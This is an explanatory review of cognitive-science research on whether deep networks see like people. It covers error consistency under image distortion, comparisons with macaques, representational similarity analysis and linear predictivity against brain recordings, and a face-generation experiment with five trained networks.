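They first converted each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out values crowded near 100%. They then subtracted the average logit on undistorted pictures from the average on distorted ones, and divided by the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. People averaged a logit of 2.14 on undistorted pictures, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowered their accuracy to about 70%, a logit of 0.85, would therefore score (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or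 −4.6.

On this scale, pictures that look nothing alike can be equally hard. For example, one setting that blurs a picture and another that leaves only fine detail affected people similarly.

Xu and colleagues used 14 of the distortion types from the 2021 benchmark, which gave 65 combinations of type and strength, with four people in each. They used a statistical procedure to sort the scores into four groups: reference (little or no loss of accuracy), mild, severe, and extreme (people were only guessing). They left out the extreme group when they ranked the models, which seems right because agreement about errors is meaningless when nobody can recognise anything.

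They tested 31 models. Thirteen were CNNs, and nine were vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn by matching pictures to text. The other nine were listed as vision transformers, although one of them, EfficientNet, is a CNN. Besides error consistency, they used a stricter measure called misclassification agreement, which covers only the pictures both observers got wrong and measures how often they gave the *same* wrong answer. Both measures correct for chance. If a person calls a blurred horse a dog and the machine calls it a car, that counts as agreement for error consistency but not for misclassification agreement.

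By error consistency, people's errors resembled other people's more than they resembled almost any model's. Even under mild distortion, one person's mistake predicted another person's answer better than it predicted a model's. On misclassification agreement, however, several models came close to the human level when distortion was mild, so Xu and colleagues' conclusion that no model approaches the level of agreement among people is too strong for that measure. Some pictures apparently mislead people and machines into giving the same wrong answer.

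How closely a model's errors matched people's depended on the type of model and the severity of the distortion. On an average of the two measures, relative to the agreement among people, vision-language models ranked high at every level of distortion. CNNs ranked above vision transformers under mild distortion but below them under severe distortion. (The paper's introduction reverses the CNN and transformer results, but its abstract and results section agree with each other.) A single ranking across all levels of distortion would have hidden this change in order.

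People's patterns of errors also changed, depending more on how hard a distortion was (a standardised difference of 0.60) than on what kind it was (0.16). Under severe distortion, people agreed less with each other, especially in which wrong answers they gave. With very low contrast, for instance, they failed on much the same pictures but named different things.

The method makes pictures equally hard for people, but not for models, so unequal accuracies still limit how high error consistency can be. If heavy blur leaves people 60% right and a CNN 10% right, their expected agreement by chance is 0.42, and they can agree on at most half the pictures. Their error consistency therefore cannot exceed 0.14, even if the CNN is right only where people are. The CNNs' values near zero under severe blur and noise may partly reflect how many pictures the CNNs got wrong. Dividing by the agreement among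 people does not remove this limit.

The results also concern older models and human answers from the 2021 benchmark, so they do not establish what mistakes the systems released in 2026 make. They do not show why vision-language models did well either, because these models differ from the CNNs in both their training pictures and their use of text.

### A comparison with monkeys

Testing another species can help separate the effects of language from those of vision. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared three macaque monkeys, 33 people and seven DNNs in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*. *eLife* published the study as a reviewed preprint in July 2026, and the researchers have not yet revised it.

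A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and dragged it to one of two boxes. The correct box depended on a hidden rule, such as whether the picture showed something animate or inanimate, and the monkey got juice for choosing correctly. After several days of training on about a hundred pictures, the monkey saw new ones, and the researchers counted only its first attempt at each. The monkeys completed about 315,000 trials across 26 tasks and subtasks.

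They learned many of the rules surprisingly well. They reached about 90% accuracy at telling animate things from inanimate ones within six days, and between 75% and 93% on large sets of new photographs. Their mistakes were on untypical examples, such as a coiled snake or a roast chicken, which counted as inanimate. The researchers tested the networks without the dragging task. They fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal activations, using the same training pictures, and tested it on the same new ones.

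People inferred each rule within 20 to 30 trials and then made almost no mistakes. That left too few errors to compare, so Zhang and colleagues also used reaction times. They fitted a standard model of decision-making in which evidence drifts towards one of two boundaries. The drift is faster for easier pictures, so its speed combines choices and reaction times into one measure of difficulty. The difficulty of pictures for people and for monkeys had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.43, depending on the task. Outlines were harder than filled silhouettes for people, monkeys and the networks, even though the two contain the same shape.

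People were nearly perfect on two rules that depend on knowledge, but monkeys and networks trained only on images did much worse. When separating things associated with fire from things associated with water, the monkeys scored 46–64% on new pictures and the networks scored 53–75%. When separating objects of Eastern and Western culture, the monkeys were at chance and the networks scored 46–60%. CLIP, which had also learned from text, was above chance on both.

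Zhang and colleagues then combined all the tasks and used the results for each picture to calculate how far apart the observers were. People were closest to CLIP and SigLIP2, another model trained on images with text, and monkeys were closest to networks trained without language. This fits the finding that vision-language models did well under distortion, but it is weaker evidence about mistakes than it seems, because the distance depends on how often an observer is right as well as on which pictures it gets right. Since people were almost always right, a more accurate model is closer to them whatever mistakes it still makes. Correlations avoid this problem and gave similar results, but people made so few mistakes that there was little pattern to compare.

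A journal reviewer also pointed out that monkeys and people may have applied different rules. A monkey can sort animals from objects correctly without having a concept of "animate". The researchers plan to check whether the pictures that monkeys consistently get wrong also slow people down.

### What makes a comparison fair

A monkey that cannot sort Chinese lanterns from violins by culture may see both perfectly well. Its failure shows either that it lacks the cultural knowledge or that six days of juice rewards did not teach it the rule. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction between performance (what a system does on a test) and competence (what it is able to do) to machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) reports his argument that two systems with similar competence can perform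 differently because of constraints such as memory capacity.

A fair comparison requires people and machines to do the same task and choose from the same answers. In the 2020 experiment on error consistency, people chose from 16 categories, while the networks had learned a thousand, including many breeds of dog. Geirhos and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities over all the breeds to get one figure for "dog". Without a step like this, a network could lose marks for naming a breed instead of "dog".

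Viewing time is harder to match. People in that experiment saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to look around it. A standard CNN processes a picture in one pass, so more time would not change its answer. The result may therefore hold only for brief viewing, since people given several seconds might make different mistakes.

It may be impossible to give people and machines equal familiarity with a task, because people have a lifetime of visual experience. Funke and colleagues re-examined a claim that networks without feedback connections have trouble judging whether two shapes are the same. The networks behind that claim had at most six layers. When they gave ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, 28,000 examples of each problem, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems. With only 1,000 examples, it did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones, but nobody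 knows how a human visual system with no previous experience would do with that many. Similarly, when pictures are distorted, for example with noise, the comparison partly measures practice if only the network or only the person has seen such pictures before.

The choice of pictures can also favour one side. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and coarsened photographs until people could only just recognise the object, then reduced them one step further. At that last step, the share of people who were correct fell by 0.71, while the machines' accuracy fell by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the machines lack. However, they had chosen the crops to be at the limit of human recognition. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network to choose the crops, the network's probability for the correct answer fell by 0.99. Recognition can therefore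 drop sharply in both people and machines, but at different crops, whereas the first experiment seemed to show a sharp drop only in people.

High accuracy can also be misleading, because a network may succeed at a task without learning the concept being tested. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among stray lines. It scored 99.95%, against 88% for people, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines. People scored 91% with white lines instead of black. Another network, which could use only small patches of the picture, scored close to 90% on the original task without following an outline round. It could exploit the fact that short lines with a free end occurred only in open outlines.

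People who rely on a machine depend on its performance. If a car has a competence it doesn't use, that competence does not protect a pedestrian. The distinction between competence and performance still matters for choosing a remedy, since a system that lacks practice may need only more examples. It also matters for the science, because an unfair test can create an apparent difference between people and machines or hide a real one.

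### Erring together for different reasons

Two systems may work in different ways even when the comparison is fair and their error consistency is high. Geirhos and colleagues say that similar errors are necessary for similar strategies, but not sufficient. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that put a list in the same order by different steps.

Two observers with the same strategy may still err on different pictures if their errors come mainly from random lapses of attention. Low agreement between their errors is good evidence of different strategies only when each observer's mistakes depend on the picture. Agreement among people is a useful yardstick here, and it was far from perfect, at 0.331.

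This insufficiency is more serious for the Glasgow agenda, because two systems can also make the same errors while using different stimulus features. A person might recognise horses by the head, and a network might recognise them by the texture of the coat. If thick fog hides both head and coat in 20 of 100 horse photographs, and the person and the network get those 20 wrong and the other 80 right, their error consistency is 1 even though they use no feature in common.

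Xu and colleagues consider the possibility that CNNs matched people under mild distortion because shape and texture were both still partly visible, so people and CNNs could reach the same answers from different cues. Their answers diverged when the distortion became severe.

Visual illusions, where people's errors are most distinctive, pose the same problem. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still pattern of coloured rings appears to turn. Researchers reported in 2018 that an artificial network reproduced the effect. Funke and colleagues point out that people need to make small eye movements or blink to see the illusion, which the network could not do.

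## Does matching brain activity show that the computation is the same?

People and networks can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so researchers also compare the processing that leads to their answers. They show the same images to a person and a network, record activity in the person's brain and activations in the network's layers, and calculate how well the two match.

Many of the human recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. For each image the person sees, fMRI gives a number for every voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The two standard ways to compare these numbers with a network's activations are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and linear predictivity.

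### Comparing tables of differences

A voxel has no natural counterpart among the units of a network. RSA gets round this by comparing how each system relates the images to one another:

1. Show both systems the same images, and record each system's pattern of activity for every image.
2. Within each system, take every pair of images and calculate how different their two patterns are. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the patterns, which is 0 when they rise and fall together.
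3. Put each system's differences into a table.
4. Correlate the two tables.

If an area of the brain responds similarly to a horse and a donkey but very differently to a teapot, a layer that does the same gets a high score. The tables grow quickly with the number of images. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested its models on 102 video clips, which make 5,151 pairs.

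### Predicting activity with a weighted sum

Linear predictivity is more direct. Researchers take the responses of one voxel, *y*, and look for weights that turn the network's activations, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, into a prediction:

predicted *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

For each voxel, software chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors on a set of training images plus a penalty for large weights, λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …). Without the penalty, a network with thousands of units could fit noise in the recording. The researchers then freeze the weights, predict the voxel's responses to new images, and compare the predictions with the recording.

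This helps the network a lot. Suppose 990 of a layer's 1,000 units respond to texture and the other ten to size. If a voxel responds to size, the software can give those ten units large weights and the rest weights near zero. The layer will then predict the voxel well, even if the network names objects by their texture. A good score therefore shows that the layer contains enough information to predict the voxel, but not that the network uses that information to name objects. Meta's *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* makes this explicit by defining a representation as "linearly readable information".

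### A texture system that matches a size system

Both methods can find a perfect match between systems that share no features. Suppose one system responds only to an animal's size and another only to the roughness of its coat. Each has a single unit whose activation equals the property it measures, so the difference between two patterns is the difference between two numbers.

Someone tests them on three pictures in which the bigger animals have rougher coats. Size and roughness are both 1 in picture A, 2 in B and 5 in C. The tester then edits only the coats, changing the roughness to 2 in A, 5 in B and 1 in C.

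| Pair | Size system | Texture system, original coats | Texture system, edited coats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

On the original pictures, the two systems have identical tables, so their RSA score is 1. Editing the coats changes the texture system's table but not the size system's, and the score falls to −0.5.

Linear predictivity fails in the same way. On the original pictures, the texture system's activation, multiplied by a weight of 1, exactly predicts the size system's. Testing the prediction on a new picture from the same source doesn't help, because an animal with size 3 will also have roughness 3. The prediction goes wrong only on the edited pictures, where it gives sizes of 2, 5 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 5.

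This is why brain activity is just one more kind of response on the 2022 ladder of equivalence. A match in brain activity on ordinary photographs shows only the first degree of equivalence, even though the recording comes from inside the head.

### One brain as the yardstick for another

A score of 0.4 means little unless we know how high a good model should score. Two people's brains don't respond identically to the same picture, so no model can match both perfectly. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose extending Alan Turing's test, which required a machine's behaviour to be indistinguishable from a person's. Their version also requires the machine's internal activity to match a person's brain activity at least as closely as another person's does.

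To apply it, researchers choose a measure such as RSA and calculate the distance between every two people's recordings, and between the model and each person. With ten people, there are 45 distances between people and ten between the model and a person. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

Like the Glasgow group, Feather and colleagues think that matching behaviour isn't enough. They also want a defined target, since a ranking shows which model is best but not how much it still has to improve. By their standard, models are closer to the target in some brain areas than people had assumed. Models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on common recordings from the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of macaques, but they fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex.

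The best argument for predicting brain activity is that it lets researchers control it. They have used networks to produce images that drive particular neurons strongly. A network that matched those neurons only because of a quirk in the test photographs would probably fail at this, because the new images wouldn't share the quirk. But success doesn't show that the network and the brain go through the same steps.

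The test's proposers admit that poor data make it easier to pass. With few people and noisy recordings, a statistical test may miss a real difference. The proposers treat a pass on such data as a reason to collect better data.

A more basic problem is that the test has the faults of whichever measure the researcher picks. If everyone in the sample coded size, the texture system above would be exactly as close to each person as they are to one another, so it would pass. Feather and colleagues place such measures at Marr's algorithmic level. That is too generous in the Glasgow sense of "algorithmic", because passing the test doesn't establish which features the system uses or which steps it follows.

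### Why training makes a network more brain-like

A high score also doesn't show why a network matches the brain. Most studies compare ready-made networks that differ in architecture, training method and training images, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. The Meta researchers trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch, which let them vary the size of the network, the amount of training and the type of image separately. They compared these networks with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four, all looking at photographs.

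All three factors made a difference. Before training, the largest version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.03 with the voxels' responses. Training raised the average to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. In a separate comparison of smaller versions, a fiftyfold increase in size, from 21 million weights to 1.1 billion, raised the average only from 0.096 to 0.107.

To test the effect of the images, the researchers trained three copies of the same network on ten million images each, using everyday photographs for the first, satellite pictures for the second, and microscope pictures of cells for the third. The first copy matched brain activity best, even in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

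The order of processing also matched to some extent. Early layers best predicted activity in areas near V1, and later layers best predicted activity further away, with a correlation of 0.38 between a layer's position and the distance from V1. Early layers also best predicted the earliest MEG signals, though the paper gives the correlation between layer position and MEG timing as 0.96 in its text and 0.84 in a figure caption. A match in order comes closer to showing that the steps are the same than a single overall score does, but two systems can go from simple to complex features in the same order and still compute different things at each stage.

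Because the researchers changed the training themselves, this is good causal evidence about what raises brain-similarity scores. It is weaker evidence about which visual content is responsible, because everyday photographs differ from satellite pictures in their objects, textures, lighting and viewpoint. They also look more like the photographs in the brain experiments, so of the three networks, only the one trained on them was working with familiar material. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a voxel's responses, although noise in the recordings limits how much any model could predict.

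### A brain-like score from a patch of pixels

The size and texture example is invented, but the same thing can happen with real networks and brain recordings. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one copy of a CNN on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with a single pixel changed, in a position that gave away the category. The second network learned to use only the pixel. Its accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it.

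The researchers controlled where the pixels went. When they put pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network treated as similar, the RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's table.

The next experiment used recordings from macaque IT and added small patches to the pictures instead of single pixels. A network that could classify pictures only by the patch matched the monkeys' table of differences as well as a normally trained network did. Both its accuracy and its RSA score collapsed when the patches were missing. A high RSA score therefore doesn't rule out that a network relies on a shortcut if the test images contain that shortcut too.

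This demonstration was rather contrived. The researchers used the monkeys' own table to decide where to put the patches, and the monkeys had seen the pictures without them. A final experiment partly addresses this weakness because it didn't use a brain's table. The pictures came from six categories that researchers often use for such comparisons, including faces and bodies. The researchers placed the pixels according to the obvious family tree of the categories, with animate things near one another and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting network matched human IT as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. With randomly placed pixels, the match was significantly worse.

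A cue may produce a good match just by following the family tree, and many ordinary cues probably do follow it. Dogs look more like cats than like aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as shape. Dujmović and colleagues do not claim to have shown that such confounds produced the matches in published studies, and they call their results "not an indictment of RSA per se". They recommend using RSA to test a definite hypothesis. For example, a researcher who suspects that an area responds to brightness can build the table that brightness alone would produce and compare it with the brain's.

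The scores in these experiments rose and fell with the choice of images, so we can't conclude much from a match on one set. This is true even if a representation is just a set of similarities, as a defender of RSA could argue. On that view, two systems with the same table of similarities represent the world in the same way, whatever features they use.

### What is a good prediction worth?

Bowers and colleagues object that one system can predict another without working the same way. In an example they take from Guest and Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but has a quite different mechanism. Bowers and colleagues contrast studies that only score predictions with controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property of an image to find out whether it matters.

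The critics' main target is Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. The researchers who collected one of its data sets varied the size, position and orientation of objects. Brain-Score averages over all these changes, so the score doesn't show how a model handles any of them.

The rankings were also unreliable. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, the comparison with IT relied on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245.

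They suspect that texture is one of the confounds behind good scores. Shape and texture go together in natural photographs, so a network's responses to texture could predict brain activity that reflects shape. The most direct evidence they cite is an unpublished experiment in which networks predicted macaque activity much better when the images contained a telltale patch. This shows that linear predictivity can depend on a confound, but not that texture is one. Testing that directly would require brain recordings for pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

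Critics also claim that networks predict IT largely by processing what is behind the object. Feather and colleagues reply that IT carries information about more than an object's category, so a network that uses the background to predict IT responses may be getting something right. This is a fair point, and it shows why researchers should check whether the brain uses a cue before calling it a confound.

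Feather and colleagues also point out that RSA and linear predictivity generally favour the same types of network across several species and brain areas, but Höfling and colleagues cite studies in which different measures ranked models inconsistently. Even if the two measures agreed, that wouldn't rule out a confound, since both fail on the one in the size and texture example.

Another open question is whether networks predict brain activity better when their activations vary along more independent dimensions. Bowers and colleagues cite research that found this for the visual cortex, whatever the networks' other properties. This would mean that good scores come partly from having a wide range of activations to choose from. Feather and colleagues cite other studies that did not find such a general relationship.

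The journal that published the original objection also published commentaries by other researchers. According to *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, many commentators conceded that current networks explain psychological experiments poorly. Some noted that networks with better object recognition had begun to do worse on Brain-Score. Several nevertheless considered the ability to process photographs a minimum requirement for a model of vision, which many older psychological models don't meet. Bowers and colleagues consider that ability a bonus rather than a requirement.

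Wichmann and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that future networks couldn't overcome the failures. Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never recommended giving up on networks. The two sides therefore disagree less about the future of networks than about what counts as evidence for them. Bowers and colleagues have the better case on evidence, because an experimenter learns more by varying a property of the image than by making a prediction slightly more accurate.

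### Can the method find the right model?

Even without a confound, fitting can make different networks hard to tell apart. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how hard with 20 vision models by generating data from a known model and checking whether the method identified that model. Their data were choices, not brain recordings, but they fitted the models with the same kind of weighted sums.

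The choices came from an experiment in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. The researchers used about 4.5 million such judgements of 1,854 photographs. For each model, they mixed the activations in its last suitable layer by multiplying them by a grid of adjustable weights. They then used the mixed activations to calculate how similar each pair of photographs was. The most likely odd one out is the photograph that isn't in the most similar pair.

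The researchers calculated the probability of each choice by giving each pair a score of exp(*S*/*T*), where *S* is the pair's similarity. The chance that the model picks a photograph is the score of the pair formed by the other two, divided by the sum of all three scores. A higher *T* makes the choice more random. If a horse and a donkey have a similarity of 2, each has a similarity of 0 with a teapot, and *T* is 1, the model picks the teapot about 79% of the time.

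People often disagree on this task. When 30 people judged the same photographs, a person's choice matched the most common answer among the other 29 only 67.8% of the time. The researchers adjusted *T* to make each model's choices equally variable.

The researchers then used one of the fitted models, in place of the people, to generate artificial choices. They refitted all 20 models, including that one, to these choices from scratch. If the method works, the model that generated the choices should predict them best. The researchers ran 600 of these tests for each size of data set.

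The right model won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices to learn from, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would pick the right model 5% of the time.

The errors followed a pattern, with one version of CLIP repeatedly predicting other models' choices better than those models did themselves. Even with 4.2 million choices, the method also had limited success in identifying the broad type of model. With 30 models, it correctly identified whether the right one had learned from labels, unlabelled images or images with text in only 73.7% of contests.

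Much of the trouble seems to come from fitting the models to people's choices. Fitting greatly changed which photographs some models treated as similar, and those models' choices were easier for rival models to predict. With fewer adjustable weights, the models were easier to identify but predicted people's real choices less well. A researcher who always prefers the most accurate predictions will therefore tend to choose the method that is worst at telling models apart.

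The method has some value because it does much better than guessing, especially with millions of trials. But real research is harder than this test, because the brain is not among the candidate models and the best candidate may still be wrong. It is unknown how serious this problem is for brain recordings. Avitan and Golan point out that these recordings differ too much from single choices for their figures to apply. They suggest choosing images on which the models disagree, to make each trial more informative.

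### Matching one region and the relations between regions

Brain data show signs of the same problem. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models trained without labels, had the highest overall scores on both RSA and linear predictivity. CLIP and a model trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene scored nearly as high, although these models differ greatly in design and training.

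In most brain regions, the researchers counted several models as tied with the best because their average scores lay within the margin of error around the best model's average. This rule is generous because the margin reflects differences among the ten people, even though every model was tested against the same ten. If one model scored slightly higher than another in all ten people, that would be good evidence of a real difference, but the two could still count as tied. This way of ranking models therefore separates them poorly, and tied models may not be equally good.

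The best models matched or exceeded the similarity between two individual brains in almost every region when measured by linear predictivity, so they met the brain half of the NeuroAI Turing Test on that measure. RSA showed no similar sign that models had reached the limit. The result also depends on the standard used for comparison. One person's fMRI predicts another's poorly, partly because both recordings are noisy. The standard was substantially higher when the researchers averaged nine people's recordings and used the average to predict the tenth person's.

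They then added a requirement based on how brain regions relate to one another. Comparing one person's V1 activity with the activity of every visual region in another person's brain gives a list of scores, which is V1's profile. Each region had its own profile, which was very consistent from person to person. In some regions, including V1, the profile also resembled the pattern of nerve-fibre connections in scans of 1,065 other people. A layer that really corresponds to V1 should have V1's profile, with lower scores for regions that do something different.

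For example, suppose that V1 has a score of 1.0 with V1 in other people, 0.6 with V4 and 0.2 with IT.

| | V1 | V4 | IT | Correlation with the brain's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another person | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Layer A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Layer B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.5 |

These two invented layers would tie in a conventional ranking for V1. But layer B matches every region about equally well, so there is no reason to think it performs V1's function in particular.

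No model matched the brain's profiles as well as people's profiles matched one another. The V-JEPA models matched them poorly in most regions, despite their high scores. For most regions, few models tied for best on both the score and the profile, and the V-JEPA models were usually not among them.

Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can predict brain activity well without being a good model of how the brain computes. An engineer building a brain–computer interface mainly needs accurate predictions, but these alone don't show that the network and the brain use the same algorithm.

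Their stricter test can still mistake one feature for another, because every comparison uses the same videos and nobody varied the features in them separately. If larger animals had rougher coats in every clip, a system that responds to texture would respond exactly as a size-coding region does. It would have the same scores with all the other regions, and so the same profile. Höfling and colleagues therefore call for causal tests as well as profiles.

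## How can an experiment show that people and a machine use the same features?

To find out whether an observer uses an animal's size or the roughness of its coat to recognise it, an experimenter needs pictures in which the two vary separately. A generative stimulus model can make these pictures. The agenda's founding demonstration came in 2021, when Daube and colleagues used such a model to compare people with five networks on a task about familiar faces.

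### How much a feature tells you about an answer

The experiment relies on a quantity called mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If an observer answers "yes" with probability *p* and otherwise "no", the uncertainty about the answer is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

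Suppose an observer says "that's her" whenever a face has a narrow jaw, and half of the faces do. The uncertainty about the answer is H(0.5), or 1 bit. Knowing the shape of the jaw removes all of it, so jaw shape carries 1 bit of information about the answer.

Now suppose that freckles, a texture feature, usually go with narrow jaws. Half of the faces have freckles, and texture agrees with shape on 90% of faces, so anyone who knows only whether a face has freckles can guess the answer correctly 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so texture carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer even though the observer ignores it.

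| Faces on which texture agrees with shape | Bits shape carries about the answer | Bits texture carries about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.03 |
| 50% (independent) | 1 | 0 |

The experimenter makes the pictures instead of finding them so that shape and texture can vary independently. Texture then carries no information about the object's category, but shape still carries 1 bit.

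Redundancy is the information that two sources share about a third thing. Suppose a person rates faces on four equally likely levels, one for each combination of a wide or narrow nose and a wide or narrow jaw. A network that registers only the nose carries 1 bit of information about the rating, and so does a measurement of the jaw, but these are different bits, so the redundancy is 0 bits. A measurement of the nose would carry the same bit as the network, so their redundancy would be 1 bit.

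The Glasgow experiment measures how much a network's predictions and the shape of a face overlap in predicting a person's ratings. This overlap, called redundancy, is high when both predict the same ratings on the same trials.

### A program that makes faces

The generator started from three-dimensional scans of 357 people's faces. Each scan recorded the face's shape, as the positions of 4,735 points on its surface, and its texture, as a colour image of that surface.

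The researchers first calculated how sex, age and ethnicity affect the shape and texture of faces. This gave them an average face for any combination of the three. They subtracted the matching average from each scan, leaving what was individual to that person. They then broke these differences down into components, each a separate way in which faces depart from the average. Giving the components random weights produces a new person's face.

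Shape and texture have separate components, so the program can put one person's skin on another person's face shape. It can also add a person's individual differences to the average face of 80-year-olds or of the opposite sex, which produces something like that person's parent or sibling. It then makes a picture of the face from a chosen angle and in chosen lighting.

### Five networks with different goals

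The researchers combined 500 random sets of individual differences with two sexes and two ethnicities, and added four real colleagues, for a total of 2,004 identities. They made an image of each identity for every combination of three ages, seven expressions, nine viewing angles and nine lighting angles, which gave 3,408,804 images.

They trained five networks on these images, giving each a different training goal. All five used the same type of CNN to compress a picture into a short list of numbers, called the embedding.

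| Network | Training goal |
|---|---|
| Triplet network | Give similar embeddings to pictures of the same person and different ones to pictures of different people |
| Identity classifier | Name which of the 2,004 people the picture shows |
| Multi-task classifier | Name the person, and also the sex, ethnicity, age, expression, viewing angle and lighting angle |
| Autoencoder | Rebuild the original picture from the embedding |
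| View-invariant autoencoder | Build a front view of the face from the embedding, whatever the angle of the original |

This design makes it easier to trace a difference in results to the training goal than ready-made networks would. The triplet network is a partial exception because its embedding had only 64 numbers, while the others had 512.

### Fourteen people who knew the faces

The human ratings came from an earlier Glasgow experiment. The 14 participants, seven men and seven women, had worked at the university's neuroscience institute for at least six months and knew the four colleagues. On each trial, a participant saw six random faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant completed 7,200 trials over several days, 1,800 for each colleague.

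The participants worked from memory. The six faces always matched the colleague's sex, age and ethnicity, and were all shown from the front under the same frontal light, so they differed only in individual shape and texture. Before generating the random faces, the researchers removed the colleague's own scan from the database so that none of the faces would use data from it.

### Stage one: predicting the ratings

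The researchers ran the same faces through the networks. For each participant and each colleague, they fitted a weighted sum of the values in a network's embedding to part of the ratings and tested how well it predicted the rest, as in linear predictivity.

They did the same with three simpler sets of numbers: the generator's shape settings, its texture settings, and a description of the pixels. The pixel description came from principal component analysis, which finds the patterns of pixels that best summarise a collection of pictures and describes each picture as a mixture of those patterns. They used 512 patterns, which captured 99.6% of the variation in a sample of 18,000 training images. This method has no layers and no training goal, so it was a good check on whether a deep network was needed.

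The texture settings could not predict the ratings, but the shape settings could. Of the networks, the view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best and the ordinary autoencoder came a close second. Both did about as well as the shape settings themselves. (The statistical analysis gave a 75% probability that the view-invariant autoencoder was better than the shape settings, which is too weak to call a difference.)

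Some networks predicted the ratings more accurately than others because their predictions overlapped more with those from shape. Adding the shape settings to either autoencoder's embedding didn't improve the predictions, so each embedding already contained the information in the shape settings that helped predict the ratings.

The pixel analysis was almost as good as the autoencoders, which surprised the researchers. This was probably because every face pointed the same way under the same light. A wider jaw would change much the same pixels every time, so a mixture of pixel patterns could substitute for a description of shape.

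The models also predicted a participant's ratings better than other participants' ratings did. People therefore differed from one another in consistent ways.

### Stage two: finding the shape information

The researchers next examined which parts of the face's shape the predictions depended on. They first tested how much shape information each embedding contained by using it to predict the positions of the 4,735 surface points. The triplet network was the least accurate, the two classifiers were better, and the autoencoders were best. The pixel analysis made errors about as small as the autoencoders' errors. All of them tended to misjudge depth around the nose and the edges of the face, as one might expect with pictures taken from the front.

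A network's embedding can contain shape information that isn't used to predict a rating. For a participant, the weights fitted to the shape settings form a map of the face showing how moving each point affects the predicted rating. The weights fitted to a network apply to its embedding instead, so they don't form such a map.

To get one, the researchers took the network's predictions of the ratings and fitted a second weighted sum, which predicted *those predictions* from the shape settings. They could then check two things:

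- whether the network's map resembled the participant's
- whether the second weighted sum reproduced the network's predictions accurately

Both conditions are necessary. If the maps matched but the second sum reproduced the predictions badly, the predictions would depend heavily on something other than shape, or on shape in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. The two autoencoders came closest to meeting both, and the pixel analysis again did nearly as well.

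### Stage three: reconstructing a remembered face

Reverse correlation can recover some of the contents of a memory, even though nobody can scan it directly. The experimenter shows an observer many random stimuli, records the responses, and works out which properties of the stimuli went with strong responses.

For each coordinate of each surface point, the researchers fitted a straight line across the chosen faces:

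position = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × rating

Suppose the tip of the nose is on average half a millimetre further forward for every extra point of likeness. The slope *b*₁ is then 0.5, which suggests that the participant remembers the colleague as having a prominent nose. The slopes for all the points together describe a whole face. The researchers multiplied the slopes by an amplification factor. In the original experiment, they chose the factor for each participant by showing the resulting faces and finding the one that looked most like the colleague.

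The researchers applied the same procedure to the networks. They treated the face with the highest predicted rating in each set of six as the fitted model's choice, and calculated slopes from these choices. They then tried amplification factors from 0 to 50 and kept the one with the highest predicted likeness. Reverse correlation needs only stimuli and responses, so it works equally well on a person and a machine, unlike interpretability methods that need access to a network's activations.

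The view-invariant autoencoder's faces had the smallest errors relative to the faces participants remembered. Only the two autoencoders beat the pixel analysis on both error size and correlation with the remembered faces. The view-invariant autoencoder was also the most accurate network when compared with the actual scans of the colleagues, but participants' memories were more accurate.

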